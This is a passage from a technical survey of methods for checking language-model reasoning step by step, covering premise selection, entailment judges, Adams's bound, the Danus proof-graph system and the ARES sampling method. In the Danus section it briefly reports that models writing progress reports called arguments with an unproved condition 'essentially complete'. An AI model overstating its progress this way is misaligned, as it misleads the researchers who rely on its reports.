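| Correct | 96.8 | 88.8 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| Native error | 60.9 | 75.3 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Propagated error | 12.0 | 57.5 | 13.2 | 44.9 |

The large gain on propagated errors comes from traversing the graph. The judge treats the premises as correct, so it should pass every propagated error, and the program relabels the step afterwards. This works only if the judge caught the original mistake. GPT-4o missed 45% of the native errors, so many of the steps built on them had no premise marked as wrong. Better premise links didn't help. With o1-preview's premise labels in place of their own, Llama 3.1 70B scored 55.6% on propagated errors and GPT-4o scored 41.8%.

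PARC also differs from the baseline in more than its premises, since it uses two prompts and a traversal instead of one prompt. Running the traversal on the baseline's verdicts would show how much of the gain the graph provides without a shorter input. The gains on native errors, 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o, are better evidence that fewer premises help the judge, because the traversal isn't used to find those errors.

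The method also rejects more correct work. On MATH solutions with the right answer, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 96.2% to 77.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 98.6% to 91.8% for GPT-4o. Poor premise links don't explain Llama 3.1 8B's drop, because it scored only 51.7% with o1-preview's premise labels. Some of the fall was probably unavoidable, since the baseline judges did well on correct solutions by labeling nearly everything correct. Across all types of MATH solution, PARC raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 76.5% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 60.2% to 54.9%, the only overall loss among the seven models tested. Llama 3.1 8B improved on the other three collections, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size, improved on all four.

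### Later systems

More recent prompts for finding premises give more detailed instructions. *DAG-Math* (2025) asks the model to explain each step's dependencies before listing the smallest set of earlier steps it directly needs. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) tells the model not to link two steps merely because they discuss the same topic, to keep precision high. It also tells the model to include any earlier step that established a date, name or conclusion the later step reuses, to keep recall high.

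In *VeryTrace*, a model collects the base claims by reading only the question, not the reasoning chain, and listing the facts without trying to solve the problem. This reduces the risk that it will interpret the question to fit the solution. The prompt also separates facts that hold at the start from assumptions that hold throughout. For example, in a puzzle about a moving robot, "the robot is in the kitchen" may be a valid premise for step 1 but not for step 6.

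Another approach is to weight each link. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFT, which samples five chains for a problem and has a model report its confidence in each link. A link's weight within a chain is 70% confidence and 30% word overlap between the two steps. CRAFT averages the weights over the five chains, counting zero where the link is missing, and drops links that average below 0.3. A link that appears in only one chain can't average more than 0.2, so CRAFT always drops it. That suits CRAFT's goal of writing a better chain from the steps that several attempts share. A checker that did the same would risk losing real premises, because an unusual but valid step may occur in only one attempt.

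In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) use PARC's one-query method in ReasonDiag, an interactive tool for inspecting long reasoning traces. The tool splits a trace into sentences, leaves out those that make no checkable claim, such as "let's try another approach", and uses a model to find the premises of each remaining sentence. It checks factual claims against web search results and translates logical steps into formulas for Z3, a logic solver. Arcs show which later steps an error affects, and clicking a faulty step displays its premises or the evidence against it.

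The researchers tested the checker with GPT-5 on 13 traces, in which annotators had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. ReasonDiag found more of the errors than a plain GPT-5 prompt that judged each sentence, but most of the sentences it flagged were correct:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| Plain GPT-5 prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |

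One likely reason for the low precision is that the solver rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption, and writers often leave premises out. Chen and colleagues accepted more false alarms on purpose, reasoning that people can dismiss a flagged sentence faster than they can search a whole trace for a missed error. The test doesn't show whether finding premises helped, because ReasonDiag also adds web search and a solver.

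Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces. On a 7-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.25 for locating errors but 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. One participant, a mathematics student, followed the links back from a wrong answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another complained that when many lines crossed, it was impossible to see which steps were connected. Everyone used the tool, so the study can't show how much the tool helped compared with plain text.

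### Whether a narrower view still helps

Ling and colleagues wanted to limit the premises because irrelevant text misled GPT-3.5-turbo. Stronger models may cope better with long inputs, so limiting the premises might no longer help. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. In its method, a model rewrites a proof as a series of modules in ordinary language, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. A judge then checks each module separately, assuming that any other modules cited in it are correct. Another model, the calibrator, reviews the judge's objections and decides which steps of the original solution are wrong.

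The researchers ran GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written solutions to competition problems with a label for each step. They compared the full method with a whole-chain judge, and also tried versions that changed what the judge saw or left out a stage:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| One original step and the problem | Lower precision and recall than when the judge also saw the whole solution |
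| One original step, with the whole solution in view | More cautious than the whole-chain judge; needed six runs to find as many errors as that judge found in one |
| Rewritten proof, judged in one pass | Better than the whole-chain judge |
| Separate modules, no calibrator | Worse than the whole-chain judge |
| Separate modules with the calibrator | Best overall |

Removing context without replacing it gave the worst results. Part of the method's benefit comes from stating the premises clearly, because the rewritten proof was easier to judge even in a single pass. Checking the modules separately helped further, but only after the calibrator had reviewed the objections. Without that review, the judge's verdicts on separate modules were less useful than an ordinary reading of the whole solution.

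The advantage held for stronger models. On research papers with known errors, the method beat the whole-chain judge with GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini and the full GPT-5.4. Barkallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, on 16 research-level proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. The full method found 66% of the errors and the whole-chain judge found 54%, a difference of only about three errors. Their precision was nearly equal (77% and 76%).

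*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes wrong steps that fit everything before them, so their errors show up only in later reasoning. A strict entailment judge should reject such a step if it doesn't follow from its premises, but a judge that checks only for consistency will accept it. The paper's method therefore also tests whether each block of reasoning leads coherently to the next. If the two tests disagree, it examines that part of the chain in smaller steps.

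Joining correct pieces can also create new mistakes. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research mathematics that stores each proved statement with links to the statements its proof uses. For one problem, the resulting graph grew to 3,157 statements and 8,616 links, with chains up to 54 statements deep. The verifier checks one new statement at a time and can look up the statements its proof cites. Liu and colleagues report that the verifier almost never accepted a faulty proof. But when the system turns the graph into a paper, it shortens arguments and adds connecting sentences that the verifier hasn't checked. This can introduce errors where the pieces join, so the verifier checks the finished paper again, as a whole or in large self-contained parts.

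In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) always give the model the whole problem and solution, because a judge that sees only one part may report errors that aren't there. Their system, OSVerify, prompts a model to focus on one part of the solution at a time and propose errors. A second prompt contains one proposed error and the full solution, and asks whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

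The same second stage can follow a check with restricted premises. Nie and colleagues added it to the module method of Barkallah and colleagues, using gpt-oss-120b, a relatively weak model, on Hard2Verify. They measured how many flawed solutions each version could reject while rejecting no more than a set share of the valid ones:

| Valid solutions wrongly rejected | Modules with voting | Modules with the second stage |
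|---|---|---|
| None | 0% of flawed solutions rejected | 92.6% |
| At most 5% | 89.6% | 94.4% |

The separate modules were already good at finding errors, but with voting alone, every cut-off that rejected any flawed solutions also rejected a valid one. Checking each objection against the full solution mostly fixed this. The researchers chose the cut-offs using the same solutions they tested on, so results on new problems would probably be somewhat lower.

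## Accepting, rejecting and withdrawing claims

With a yes-or-no judge, the basic rule needs only two lists, one for accepted claims and one for rejected claims:

1. Put every base claim on the accepted list.
2. Ask the judge whether the accepted claims entail the next derived claim.
3. If the judge answers yes, add the claim to the accepted list. If not, add it to the rejected list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no derived claims remain.

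A chain with m derived claims takes m calls to the judge. If the rejected list is empty at the end, the chain is hard-sound, since every derived claim scored 1 given the claims before it.

A perfect judge of deduction could test each claim against the base claims alone and reach the same verdicts, because whatever follows from the accepted claims also follows from the base claims. Real judges need the intermediate claims because they can't follow long deductions in one step, so the order of the claims matters. If a writer states a result before arguing for it, the checker may reject the result before it reaches the argument. Rechecking the rejected claims at the end would fix this, but it would also give the checker another chance to wrongly accept each false claim.

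### False acceptances and false rejections

The judge can accept a claim that doesn't follow or reject one that does. In the fraction problem, suppose the judge overlooks the miscopied digit and accepts x / (3x − 7) = 3/5. If the reasoner's algebra is correct from there on, a judge that compares each line with the one above it will also accept 5x = 9x − 21 and x = 21/4. The accepted list then contains three wrong claims because of one wrong verdict, and the procedure has no step for going back to the first.

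Now suppose the reasoner copies the fraction correctly, but the judge rejects x / (3x − 7) = 2/5. The next claim, 5x = 6x − 14, then has to follow from the question and the first two steps. To check it, the judge must both set up the equation and cross-multiply, which many judges could do. If the judge rejects this claim too, it must solve the whole problem to accept x = 14. Each rejection adds to the reasoning needed to check the next claim, but a single acceptance can remove that extra work. Once the judge accepts 5x = 6x − 14, for example, x = 14 is an easy step.

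A stricter judge makes fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. Nie and colleagues measured this trade-off for gpt-oss-120b on whole solutions. They scored each solution by the share of repeated runs that gave a "reject" verdict. The table shows how many flawed solutions they could reject at each limit on false rejections. Putnam100 contains university competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems.

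| Valid solutions wrongly rejected | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60.9% | 29.5% |
| At most 5% | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| At most 10% | 45.5% | 75.6% | 48.8% |

Asking for more verdicts stopped helping after a point. The researchers chose a weak model to imitate problems that are too hard for the judge, so current models would do better on the same solutions.

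The reliability of accepted claims also depends on how often the reasoner is wrong. Suppose a judge with o4-mini's rates from the C2-Faith test (92% of faulty steps caught, 10.4% of correct ones flagged) checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. It accepts 8 of the wrong claims and about 806 of the correct ones, so about 1% of the accepted claims are wrong. If 500 of the claims were wrong, the same judge would accept 40 wrong claims and 448 correct ones, and about 8% of the accepted claims would be wrong.

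### Definitions, assumptions and corrections

Some steps in a chain are not inferences. "Let the numerator be x", for example, chooses notation, so it is neither true nor false and nothing entails it. You et al. have the entailment model score such a step like any other claim. A model that follows its instructions literally could label it neutral, and rejecting it would leave x undefined in every later step.

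A checker can accept a step that introduces a name without testing it for entailment, provided the name is new and the thing it names exists. "Let p be the largest prime number" has the same form as "let the numerator be x", but it fails the second condition because there is no largest prime. Some steps also make a claim, such as "let the denominator be 3x − 7", which is acceptable only because it matches the question.

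Assumptions are harder to handle. A proof that there is no largest even number might begin, "Suppose N is the largest even number." Arithmetic rules this out, so the judge should reject it, but the rest of the proof depends on it. If the checker instead adds the assumption to the accepted list, it stays there after the proof ends. The list then contains a contradiction, and any claim follows from it.

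Natural deduction, a style of formal proof that Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski introduced independently in 1934, limits where an assumption applies. A proof may assume anything, but every line records the assumptions it depends on. Discharging an assumption means drawing a conclusion that no longer depends on it.

| Line | Claim | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N is the largest even number | assumption | line 1 |
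| 2 | N + 2 is even | follows from line 1 | line 1 |
| 3 | N + 2 is greater than N | arithmetic | nothing |
| 4 | N is not the largest even number | follows from lines 2 and 3 | line 1 |
| 5 | There is no largest even number | lines 1 and 4 conflict | nothing |

Line 5 discharges the assumption, and later lines may not use lines 1, 2 or 4. A proof can also discharge an assumption without reaching a contradiction. If assuming A leads to B, the proof may conclude "if A, then B". Proofs by cases are similar. If either A or B must hold, and C follows from each separately, the proof may conclude C.

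An entailment checker can handle an assumption by writing it into each claim that depends on it. For example, "If N is the largest even number, then N + 2 is even" follows from ordinary arithmetic, so the judge can accept it and the checker can keep it permanently. It can be hard to tell where an assumption ends, because writers usually mark the start with a word such as "suppose" but often leave the end unmarked. A result that holds in only one case may then be mistaken for a general one.

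Proofs by cases have a further problem if the judge accepts claims that are only likely. Makinson (2012) points out in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* that combining overlapping cases can lower the probability of the conclusion. Suppose an office has ten engineers and ten cyclists. Nine people are both, and all nine drink coffee, while the other engineer and the other cyclist don't. Then 90% of the engineers and 90% of the cyclists drink coffee, but only 9 out of 11 people in the combined group do, or 82%. A checker with a cut-off of 85% would accept the conclusion in each case, even though its probability for the combined group is below the cut-off. This can't happen if the cases don't overlap.

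Reasoners also correct themselves, with remarks such as "wait, the fraction is 2/5, not 3/5". If the checker has already rejected the equation with 3/5, it can treat the correction as another claim to test. If it has accepted the equation, it must remove that equation and every claim that depends on it, which requires a dependency graph recording the premises the checker used to accept each claim. Some of the removed claims may have other support, so the checker should test them again. It should also test the correction, because reasoners sometimes withdraw claims that were right.

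A chain with a corrected mistake isn't hard-sound, even if the conclusion doesn't depend on the mistake. For such a chain, checking whether the conclusion is on the accepted list is more useful.

A checker may need to withdraw a claim even when nobody has made a mistake. Most readers would accept that Sarah, in her running shoes, was going for an evening run, until a later claim established that she then drove to the gym. Extra premises never undo a deductive conclusion, but Makinson notes that a single one can reduce the probability of a merely likely conclusion from nearly 1 to 0. He cites a 2008 result by Johnson and Parikh that a randomly chosen extra premise usually does little harm, but the premises in an argument are not chosen at random. The basic algorithm never returns to a claim it has accepted, so it would still list Sarah's run as accepted.

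### The arithmetic of long chains

If each of fifty steps is 99% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The table shows this probability for other numbers of steps and levels of reliability.

| Number of steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
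| 50 | 7.7% | 60.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 664 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 51.5% | 93.6% |

Errors in real chains are seldom independent. A misread question can spoil many steps at once, so errors tend to cluster, which leaves more chains with no errors. If each step in a fifty-step chain is correct 99% of the time, the chance that every step is correct can be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever occur in the same chain, to 99%, if all fifty steps always fail together.

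Clustering makes repeated checking less effective at removing errors, because judges may miss the same ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Twelve rounds of checks with three AI systems found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, the system of Nie and colleagues, then found one that affected three places. If each round had had an independent 30% chance of finding the error, all twelve would have missed it only about 1.4% of the time.

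The 50% figure is an instance of a general result known as Adams's bound, after the philosopher Ernest Adams. Call the probability that a claim is false its uncertainty, U. If premises A₁, …, Aₙ entail a conclusion C, then

U(C) ≤ U(A₁) + … + U(Aₙ).

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore no greater than the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with first establishing this result in 1966.

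The bound also covers chains whose steps are only likely. Each step becomes a premise of the form "if the claims this step uses are true, so is its conclusion". These premises and the base claims together deductively entail the final claim. If the base claims are certain and there are fifty such premises, each with an uncertainty of 1%, the final claim has an uncertainty of at most 50%, whether or not the errors are independent.

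If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities reaches the bound. If some premises are unnecessary or overlap, a tighter bound applies. The encyclopedia gives an example with the conclusion "p, and either q or r" and the premises p, q, r and s, whose uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. These add up to a bound of 9/11. The conclusion doesn't need s, and leaving it out lowers the bound to 5/11. Since either q or r would be enough without the other, only half of each one's uncertainty counts, which lowers the bound to 3/11.

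Steps in a chain that the conclusion doesn't depend on add nothing to the conclusion's uncertainty, and a second derivation of an intermediate result reduces that uncertainty. A checker that keeps a dependency graph can account for both.

### The lottery and the preface

Philosophers have long debated whether someone who accepts many likely claims should also accept that all of them are true. Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox in 1959 and published it in 1961. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999, which seems high enough to accept that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. If accepting two claims commits a person to accepting that both are true, that person must accept that no ticket will win, which contradicts the rules of the lottery.

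In the lottery, a million uncertainties of one in a million add up to 1, so Adams's bound guarantees nothing about the combined claim. Adams and Levine observe that the paradox requires a conclusion that depends on many premises. Assuming independence can also mislead. In the lottery, multiplying the probabilities gives a 37% chance that no ticket wins, when the true chance is zero.

Makinson published the preface paradox in 1965. As a graduate student, he had noticed a textbook whose preface acknowledged that errors must remain, although the author presumably believed every statement in the book. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each is reasonable. Unlike the lottery paradox, it needs no numerical probabilities.

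A yes-or-no checker has the same problem as the textbook author. If it accepts 300 claims that each have a 99% chance of being true, and errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one is false. Yet it treats all 300 as certain when it uses them as premises for the next step.

One reply to the paradoxes is to accept only what is certain. Hard soundness applies this standard to reasoning chains, and it is workable for algebra. Kyburg objected that the standard would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world. He instead gave up the rule that acceptable claims remain acceptable when combined. But a checker can't drop the rule entirely, because many steps combine two or more accepted claims.

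Another option is to treat accepted claims as certain until something goes wrong. Makinson calls this "quick and dirty" and says it has appealed to computer scientists. This approach describes the yes-or-no algorithm well, at least if the checker can withdraw claims. Makinson accepts that people sometimes have no time for anything better, but objects that the method wastes information about how likely each claim is and leads directly back to the lottery paradox.

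Adams, and later Judea Pearl, gave a different defense of combining claims. For a fixed number of premises, the conclusion can be as close to certain as anyone wants if the premises are certain enough. A checker could therefore apply a stricter standard to longer chains. To keep the conclusion of a fifty-step chain at least 90% certain, for example, it could allow each step an uncertainty of at most 0.2%. Makinson objects that a rule justified in this way still doesn't limit how many claims a person may combine.

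Makinson himself prefers to keep the rule but treat it as "lossy", like some methods of compressing images. The uncertainty of two claims combined is at most the sum of their separate uncertainties, so the loss is limited and can be calculated. People can still accept the combined claim if they start with claims well above their standard of acceptance and don't combine too many. Carrying a probability from step to step, as ARES does, is one way to keep track of the loss.

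Makinson also argues that it can be rational to keep an inconsistent set of beliefs if the set is large and finding the error would take too much work. An author could delete statements until no serious risk of error remained, but this would leave very little of the book. It makes more sense to keep rechecking the book until further checks are no longer worth the effort, and then publish it with the warning in the preface.

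### Danus and its graph of facts

Danus, the system for research mathematics that Liu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, applies the same rule. It builds on an earlier system, Rethlas. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rethlas as a loop in which one AI agent writes a proof and another checks it. The checking agent goes through the statements in order and looks for errors and skipped steps. If a proof doesn't use one of the theorem's assumptions, the agent considers whether the assumption is unnecessary or the proof has left something out. It also looks up cited theorems to confirm that they exist and apply, and that their terms mean the same in the source as in the proof. Rethlas accepts a proof only when the checking agent reports no critical errors and no gaps.

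Rethlas keeps the whole proof in one document, while Danus divides it into facts, each consisting of a statement and a proof that the verifier has accepted. Three to nine agents, called workers, search for facts in parallel. A worker submits a statement, its proof and a list of the facts the proof uses. A new instance of the verifier, with no memory of earlier submissions, checks the proof against those facts. If the proof passes, the new fact enters the graph and every worker can use it without proving it again. If the proof fails, the worker revises and resubmits it.

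The lists of cited facts resemble the citations in Natural Program, the format Ling and colleagues designed, but workers can build only on facts that have already passed. When a fact turns out to be wrong, Danus removes it and every fact that depends on it, directly or through other facts. All of this relies on a language model's judgment. *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes this kind of review from formal proof checking, in which a program verifies a proof written in a formal language.

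Liu and colleagues found that telling a model to check its own work reduces errors only slightly, so they keep the verifier separate from the workers. But because the verifier has no memory of earlier attempts, a false claim gets a fresh chance of passing each time a worker resubmits it. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of passing, the claim would have a 57% chance of getting through within ten attempts. In the notes, Liu compares the effect of a weak verifier to a denial-of-service attack, with false lemmas piling up in the graph.

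The largest run, which produced the graph of 3,157 facts, was about matroids, which generalise independence among vectors. The task was to construct an algebraic object called a tangent class for a broad family of matroids and prove three properties of it. In three attempts, Rethlas produced no proof that passed its own check. Danus, using the same worker and verifier models, took about five days with seven workers. Only 664 of the facts in its graph supported the theorem.

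*Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications* (Cheng and Liu, 2026) contains the resulting proof and sorts the facts by role. (Liu's notes give 499 facts as needed for the main theorem. The count of 664 includes the facts behind a preliminary version that the paper also proves in full, which may explain the difference.) Of the 2,493 facts that the theorem didn't use, 229 were alternative proofs that served as cross-checks, and 562 were conditional statements that never became part of the final proof.

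Conditional facts work like the written-out assumptions described above. They are correct whether or not the condition holds, but they can't support an unconditional theorem until someone proves the condition. Liu and colleagues found that models writing progress reports tended to describe an argument with one unproved condition as "essentially complete", so they instructed the reporting agent to call a result proved only if a verified fact settles it unconditionally.

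The verifier must be very accurate because the graph is large. If errors are independent, a 90% chance that all 664 facts are correct requires an error rate of about 0.016%, or one in 6,300 facts. Liu and colleagues call the verifier's precision the "load-bearing assumption" of the design. They observed only a handful of verifier errors across six projects, but they don't report a measured error rate. One run is too short to establish a rate this low, because a verifier with three times that rate would still have about a one in five chance of checking 3,157 facts without a mistake.

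The theorem itself doesn't depend on this arithmetic alone. A faulty proof may have a true conclusion, and human mathematicians checked the finished paper.

### What went wrong

The most serious error in the graph came from a published source with a faulty definition of "nilpotent", which Danus relied on in a project about singularities (points where a geometric shape is not smooth). The verifier treats cited sources as correct, so it accepted proofs that used the definition. Human experts discovered the problem when they read the finished manuscript. Danus then revoked 23 facts, found a correct source and rebuilt the proof. Liu and colleagues report that this was the only time they needed to revoke facts in the six projects.

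Correct sources can also cause problems. In another project, Danus misread "dimension ≥ 3" in a PDF as "dimension > 3". The misreading weakened the cited theorem, so no false claim entered the graph, but Danus couldn't settle the three-dimensional case until an expert pointed out the mistake. Rethlas's rules required it to quote every cited result in full. To avoid reproducing a theorem from a copyrighted book, it cited a survey instead, but the theorem in the survey lacked the part that the proof needed.

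In the matroid project, Danus first solved the wrong version of the problem. The researchers wanted an integral tangent class, which uses only whole-number coefficients, but their prompt used the same symbol for this class and for its rational version, which allows fractions. Danus constructed the rational version, proved its properties and declared the task finished. It produced the integral version after the researchers pointed out the difference. Checking each step couldn't have caught this mistake, because every step in a proof about the rational version can be valid.

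The researchers found one gap when they checked the final matroid paper. Danus had treated Lemma 8.7 as proved without a valid argument. The lemma is true and has a short proof. The gap doesn't affect the construction of the tangent class, but it does affect the written proof of one of the three properties, a lower bound on certain numbers associated with the class.

Turning facts into prose caused errors in two of the projects. Of the 664 facts behind the matroid theorem, 629 don't appear as separate statements in the paper. The paper's first draft contained errors that weren't in the graph, and Danus corrected it section by section with the verifier's help. In the project with the misread dimension, the draft misstated a key lemma, although the facts behind it were sound. The verifier rejected that draft, and Danus repaired it without human help.

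Danus's successor, Pharos, uses fewer, larger steps. According to Liu's notes, its workers spend one to two hours on each fact, compared with about ten minutes in Danus. In a run that produced a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in geometry, the graph held 273 facts and the final proof used four. If errors are independent, four facts have a 90% chance of all being correct even if each has a 2.6% chance of being wrong. That error rate is much easier to achieve than 0.016%, but the verifier has to judge a longer and harder argument for each fact.

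## Carrying uncertainty from step to step

A yes-or-no checker treats every claim it accepts as certain. ARES, a method by You and colleagues, tracks uncertainty by running the check many times with different premises. A claim that scores 0.99 is included as a premise in about 99 of every 100 runs, so the judge occasionally tests later claims without it. With 300 such claims that don't depend on each other, a run leaves out three on average.

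Each derived claim has an entailment stability score, τ, which is its average score from the entailment model over these random sets of accepted premises. ARES flags a claim as a likely error if τ is below a cut-off.

### The definition

A premise set is a choice of which earlier claims to include. ARES writes the choice as a string α of ones and zeros, where αᵢ is 1 if claim Cᵢ is in the set and 0 if it is out. C(α) stands for the included claims. The k-th derived claim has n base claims and k − 1 derived claims before it, which makes 2ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ possible premise sets. Its score is

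τₖ = Σ E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ) · Pr[α], summed over every α.

Each term is the claim's score from one premise set, multiplied by the probability of that set. The probability builds up one claim at a time. Each base claim Cᵢ comes with a given probability pᵢ of being sound, so for the base claims

Pr[α₁ … αₙ] = the product over i of pᵢ^(αᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ).

The exponents act as a switch. The factor is pᵢ if the claim is in and 1 − pᵢ if it is out. For a derived claim, the entailment score replaces pᵢ. Writing s for E(C(α₁ … αₙ₊ₖ₋₁), Cₙ₊ₖ), the recursion is

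Pr[α₁ … αₙ₊ₖ] = Pr[α₁ … αₙ₊ₖ₋₁] · s^(αₙ₊ₖ) · (1 − s)^(1 − αₙ₊ₖ).

Because s depends on which earlier claims are in, a claim can be likely to join one premise set and unlikely to join another.

These two formulas correct misprints that appear both in the paper and in the version that You and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. The paper prints the second factor for a base claim as (1 − pᵢ)^(αᵢ). If pᵢ is 1, this gives a weight of 0 to including the claim and 1 to leaving it out, so the question itself would never be among the premises. The printed recursion multiplies by s whether or not the derived claim is included. The DebugML project page has the right formula for base claims, but its recursion uses a factor of 1 instead of 1 − s when a derived claim is left out.

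With either printed recursion, the probabilities of the premise sets don't add up to 1. For example, if three derived claims each score 1 regardless of the premises, each should have a τ of 1, but both versions give 1, 2 and 4. The paper's algorithm draws premise sets with the correct probabilities, so the misprints shouldn't affect the experimental results.

### A chain of three claims

Suppose the base claims are certain and a reasoner adds claims A, B and C. A scores 0.9 given the base claims. B scores 0.8 if A is among the premises and 0.1 if it isn't. C scores 0.9 with B and 0.05 without it, whether or not A is a premise.

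A has only the base claims before it, so its τ is 0.9. A is in the premises 90% of the time when the judge scores B, which gives B a τ of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. C has four possible premise sets:

| A | B | Probability of the set | Score of C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | in | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.648 |
| in | out | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| out | in | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
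| out | out | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |

The products add up to 0.6705, so τ for C is about 0.67. A judge that is always given all earlier claims would output 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for the three claims. C would then seem as reliable as A, although it depends on two uncertain steps.

Multiplying the three scores gives 0.648, slightly less than τ. The difference comes from the last three rows, where C gets some credit even though A or B is missing.

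DebugML shows the same effect in a chain from ClaimTrees, a synthetic dataset in which each step applies a rule for deriving one symbol from another. Claim 7 in the chain applies a rule that doesn't exist.

| Claim | Score given all earlier claims | ARES score |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Use VD → H3 to derive H3 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 6. Use H3 → AZ to derive AZ | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 7. Use AZ → SG to derive SG | 0.00 | 0.00 |
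| 8. Use SG → C6 to derive C6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Claim 8 applies a real rule, but it needs SG. Claim 7 scored 0, so it was not added to the premises, and the judge had no grounds for accepting claim 8.

A recipe on the same page is a less clear-cut example. The ingredients for an omelette leave out the cilantro, so every step that depends on it is unsound. ARES scored "heat the oil" at 0.00 and "cook the tomatoes" at 0.01, but it scored the next step, "scoop the tomatoes from the pan", at 0.21 and the four steps after that at 0.18 or 0.19. Most likely, the judge gave the scooping step some credit even without the cooking step, and the later steps then passed in roughly the runs that included the scooping step. A false acceptance can therefore spread in ARES too, although here it affected only about a fifth of the runs. The judge that saw all earlier claims scored each of these five steps at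 1.00.

### The sampling algorithm

Computing τ exactly soon becomes impractical. Even with certain base claims, the last claim in a chain of fifty has 2⁴⁹ possible premise sets, or about 563 trillion. ARES therefore estimates τ from a random sample. The paper's algorithm has eleven lines:

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Set the number of runs, N, to ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²), rounded up |
| 2 | Repeat lines 3 to 7 for each run |
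| 3 | Include each base claim Cᵢ with probability pᵢ |
| 4 | Go through the derived claims in order, repeating lines 5 and 6 |
| 5 | Show the judge the claims included so far in this run and record its score for the next claim |
| 6 | Include that claim with a probability equal to its score |
| 7–8 | End the loop over claims, then the loop over runs |
| 9–11 | For each derived claim, average the recorded scores over all runs |

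Here m is the number of derived claims, and ε and δ set the precision of the estimate. To carry out line 6, the program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and include the claim if the number is below the claim's score. In one run of the three-claim example, A scores 0.9 and the program draws 0.42, so it includes A. B scores 0.8 and the program draws 0.87, so it leaves B out. C then scores 0.05. This run adds 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 to the three averages.

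The algorithm averages the scores, although it could instead count how often each claim joins the premises. Both methods have the same long-run average, because the score τ is also the probability that the claim joins in a random run. But the scores vary less between runs. For C, their standard deviation is 0.38, compared with 0.47 for the yes-or-no draws that decide whether it joins.

If the base claims are certain and the judge always gives the same input the same score, either 0 or 1, then all runs are identical and ARES reduces to the basic yes-or-no procedure.

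### How many runs are enough

A theorem shows that with at least as many runs as the formula in line 1 gives, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every estimate is within ε of the true τ.

The proof starts with a single derived claim. In each run it gets a score between 0 and 1, and the average of this score over all possible runs is τₖ, because the algorithm draws each premise set with probability Pr[α]. The runs are independent of each other. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, then limits the chance that the estimate τ̂ₖ is far off:

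Pr(|τ̂ₖ − τₖ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²).

The next step extends this to all m claims. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. So

Pr(at least one estimate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2m · exp(−2Nε²).

The union bound doesn't require the events to be independent. This matters because one claim's draw affects the scores of later claims in the same run. The right-hand side is at most δ if exp(2Nε²) ≥ 2m/δ, and taking logarithms gives

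N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

For ten derived claims with ε = δ = 0.1, this is ln(200) / 0.02 = 264.9, so ARES needs 265 runs. The table gives the number of runs for other cases, with δ still at 0.1.

| Derived claims | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 265 | 1,060 |
| 50 | 87 | 346 | 1,382 |
| 100 | 96 | 381 | 1,521 |

Longer chains need only slightly more runs, though each run has more claims to judge. Doubling the precision (halving ε) takes four times as many runs.

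DebugML gives the bound as ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), without the m. That version covers one claim at a time and requires only 150 runs when ε = δ = 0.1. For ten claims together, the union bound with 150 runs allows a failure probability of up to 0.996, which guarantees almost nothing.

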